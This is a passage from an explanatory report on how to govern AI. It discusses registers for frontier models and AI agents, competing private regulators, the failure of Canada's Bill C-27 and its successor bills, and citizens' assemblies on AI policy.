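Businesses that bought a model would have to check that it was on the register, much as employers check whether a job applicant may legally work. Hadfield points out that officials could then stop most commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. That would be useful in an emergency, but a government that can suspend registrations has much of the power of one that grants licences and would need the same safeguards, including published criteria and a right of appeal.

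A second register would cover AI agents, which can plan and act for days without a person approving each step. If an agent orders 10,000 chairs and nobody pays, the furniture maker has to know whom to sue. Companies already register an address where people can deliver legal papers, and Hadfield would require something similar for agents. She thinks the law may eventually have to let agents own property, sue and be sued, as companies can. Agents would then also need enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm they cause. Otherwise, a business could use an agent that owns only $1,000, and the victims of a $50,000 mistake would recover almost nothing.

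Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. The government would set a target, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers. Private regulators would compete to develop tests and procedures that achieve it, and every AI company in that field would have to hire one. The government would license the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed. American stockbrokers already answer to a private regulator under government supervision, although that regulator has no competitors.

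Private regulators might attract customers by being lenient. Hadfield replies that a lenient regulator could lose its licence, and with it all its business. That threat works only if officials are likely to notice the leniency. If leniency earned a regulator an extra $10 million a year and losing its licence would cost it $100 million, leniency would pay whenever the yearly chance of getting caught was below 10%. Officials can count car crashes, so they would probably notice a lenient regulator of self-driving cars. But a regulator with poor tests for biological weapons might go years without a visible failure. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave the banks that paid them top ratings for many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

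| Test | One AI agency | Existing regulators alone | Regulators with a shared centre | Registers and private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on models, weak on particular industries | Strong on industries, often weak on models | Both, if the centre can hire specialists | Mostly private; officials must be able to judge results |
| Gaps covered | Most, if its powers extend to all uses | Harms between sectors remain | The centre can find gaps but may lack the power to fill them | Unknown models and untraceable agents, but few harms from ordinary use |
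| Speed | Years to set up | Can start now under existing law | Fast if voluntary, slower if it needs a law | Fast for registers, slow for a new industry of regulators |
| Coordination cost | High, because it overlaps with every other regulator | High when a case crosses sectors | Lower, apart from the cost of the centre | Moderate; regulators must share registers and supervise private firms |
| Accountability | Clear, but one office is easy for politicians to pressure | Unclear when no regulator owns the problem | Each can blame the other | Weak where disclosures are secret |
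| Political feasibility | Low in the United States | High | Easy to start by decree and easy to abolish | Better for registers than for private regulators |

A country could combine the best parts of these designs by keeping its sector regulators, giving them a technical centre with statutory powers, and requiring developers to register frontier models. Danielle Allen and her colleagues propose something close to this. This arrangement would cost less than replacing existing agencies, but it would work only if regulators had to respond when the centre found a gap.

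### Canada's Bill C-27

Canada tried to regulate privacy and AI in one law. Bill C-27, which the Liberal government introduced in June 2022, would have created a privacy law for businesses, a tribunal to impose penalties under that law, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which set rules for "high-impact" AI systems. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session.

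The government joined the parts on the grounds that AI threatened personal information in ways that privacy law alone could not handle. But the Speaker of the House of Commons found little connection between them in the text. In his ruling, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2022), he noted that the AI part referred to the others only once, to borrow a definition, and he let members vote on it separately. The bill then passed its second reading in April 2023 by 205 votes to 109, with only Conservatives opposed, according to openparliament.ca's *2nd reading of Bill C-27*.

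The bill then progressed slowly. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* shows that the industry committee waited five months to begin its study, heard witnesses until February 2024, and spent about seven weeks going through the text before it stopped in May. By November it had considered 11 amendments out of more than 240, according to Brian Masse, a member of the left-wing New Democratic Party.

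Many people blamed the decision to combine privacy and AI in one bill. Mike Zajko, a sociologist writing in Policy Options, called it unwise in June 2023, and the law firm Gowling WLG (2025) described a "pervasive sense" that it had held up progress. In June 2023 the Conservatives also moved to divide the bill into three, according to openparliament.ca. In December 2024 Masse asked Parliament to let the committee separate privacy from AI, saying that witness after witness had supported the idea (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #386*, 2024).

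But the committee stalled over the tribunal, which was in the privacy half of the bill, so separating the AI rules would not have settled the dispute. Under the government's plan, the privacy commissioner would investigate companies but could not fine them, and opposition parties feared that adding the tribunal would weaken enforcement. Masse accused Liberal members of talking to delay their own bill. Openparliament.ca records that one of them, Ryan Turnbull, told the committee they had "reached an impasse" but denied any filibuster.

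The AI part had serious problems of its own. In *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, Attard-Frost (2025) criticizes its vague scope, its lack of independent oversight, and a drafting process in which officials mainly consulted industry in private. The act left "high-impact" undefined, and the department that promoted Canada's AI industry would have written most of the detailed rules.

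Two other bills help separate the causes. Bill C-11, an earlier privacy bill with no AI rules, died in 2021 when the government called an election, so privacy reform could fail even without AI rules attached. The end of a session can also kill a bill that is almost finished. The cybersecurity bill C-26 had already passed third reading in the Senate when it died on the same day as C-27, according to The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead as Parliament prorogued* (2025).

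Bill C-27 was still far from passing after more than two and a half years, and it died when the parliamentary session ended. The dispute over the tribunal was the main reason it was still in committee. Combining privacy reform and AI law in one bill probably added to the delay, because it gave the committee more to study and tied the privacy reforms to a badly drafted AI law. The evidence does not show that privacy reform would have passed alone.

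Canada has since proposed separate laws enforced by a single regulator. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-36, a privacy law with no general AI rules (DLA Piper, *Canada tables Bill C-36*, 2026). A new commission would enforce it and Bill C-34, which covers social media and chatbots. The Government of Canada (2026) argues that one body can deal more coherently with problems that involve both privacy and safety, such as checking children's ages online. The commission could order companies to change their practices and fine them without a separate tribunal, which should make enforcement faster but would also put more power in one office.

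The plan has revived the argument about breadth. In *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist objects that C-34 leaves about 50 important decisions to the cabinet and to a commission that does not exist yet. Opposition members have questioned how much authority the commission would have (Collins, 2026, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*). The campaign group OpenMedia wants the commission to be more independent (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

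The privacy law also can't take effect until C-34 does, so a delay to C-34 would again hold up the privacy law. A parliamentary committee was still hearing evidence on C-34 in early December, when Geist published his testimony in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). Even if both bills pass, rules against using personal data to set individual prices are unlikely to take effect before 2028, according to paNOW's *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). By then, a company like HarbourLine could have been adjusting its customers' refunds for years.

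### Giving the public a say

Officials and company representatives would make most of the decisions under all four designs. Works councils give some employees a say in their own workplaces, but they don't include customers, patients or job seekers. A citizens' assembly is one way to include them. Organisers choose members of the public largely by lottery, give them time to question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations.

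Britain's data protection authority helped organise two smaller versions, called citizens' juries, in 2019. Eighteen people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester, chosen to reflect the wider population, each spent five days considering when AI should have to explain its decisions. In medical cases, such as diagnosing strokes, most jurors preferred a more accurate system even if it could not explain itself. For hiring and criminal justice, they cared more about getting an explanation. The authority did not have to follow the juries, but its 2020 guidance advised organisations to adapt their explanations to the situation.

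In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They recruited people to match the adult population by age, sex, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Researchers combined the most widely supported rules into a list of principles and used it to train an experimental model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The new model did about as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's principles, and it showed less social bias.

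Anthropic chose the question, and the researchers decided which proposals to merge or remove. The company had not promised to adopt the results. It continued to write the principles for its commercial models itself, though in 2024 it added one from the exercise, about respecting people with disabilities.

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people usually join AI projects after the main design decisions, and that organisers mostly inform or consult them instead of sharing control. Critics call the worst cases "participation washing". Governments can also involve people late. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss the EU's policy on AI, but the European Parliament approved the AI Act while they were still meeting.

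Elmqvist and colleagues think participation works best for systems adapted to a particular workplace or community, because community groups can't afford to take part in training a frontier model. For example, teachers could help decide how their school uses a chatbot, but not how a laboratory in California trains it.

Deliberation can be as fast as ordinary politics. Ireland's citizens' assembly began work in October 2016, and 64% of its members later voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee considered its report, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The process took 19 months, while Canada's Bill C-27 spent almost 31 months in Parliament without becoming law. Assemblies would still be too slow for an emergency, such as a model gaining the ability to hack power stations.

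Critics who call assemblies unrepresentative are partly right. For Britain's climate assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households and about 1,750 people volunteered, or 6%. The organisers chose 110 who matched the population by age, education, views on climate change and other traits. Even so, people who volunteer may differ from those who ignore the letter. Assemblies are also too small to measure public opinion accurately. The margin of error in a random sample of n people is roughly 1/√n, which is about 17 percentage points for 36 jurors and 3 points for 1,000 people. Assemblies are more useful for finding out what people think after studying a question, which an opinion poll can't show.

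Members of an assembly don't need campaign donations, so companies have less influence over them than over politicians. But an industry that supplies most of the expert witnesses could still shape the discussion. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting members call their own witnesses and publishing who paid for the event.

The biggest problem with citizens' assemblies is that governments can ignore their recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Eastern Belgium's German-speaking community has a stronger system, with a permanent council, set up in 2019, of 24 citizens chosen by lot who pick subjects for assemblies. The regional parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations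 and explain any it rejects.

A national parliament could make the same commitment for AI. An assembly would be a poor judge of whether a model can help someone make a virus, but it could reasonably consider how much privacy people should give up for better medical care, or whether an employer may reject someone without a human reading the application. Elected legislators would still make the final decision, and voters could see their reasons.
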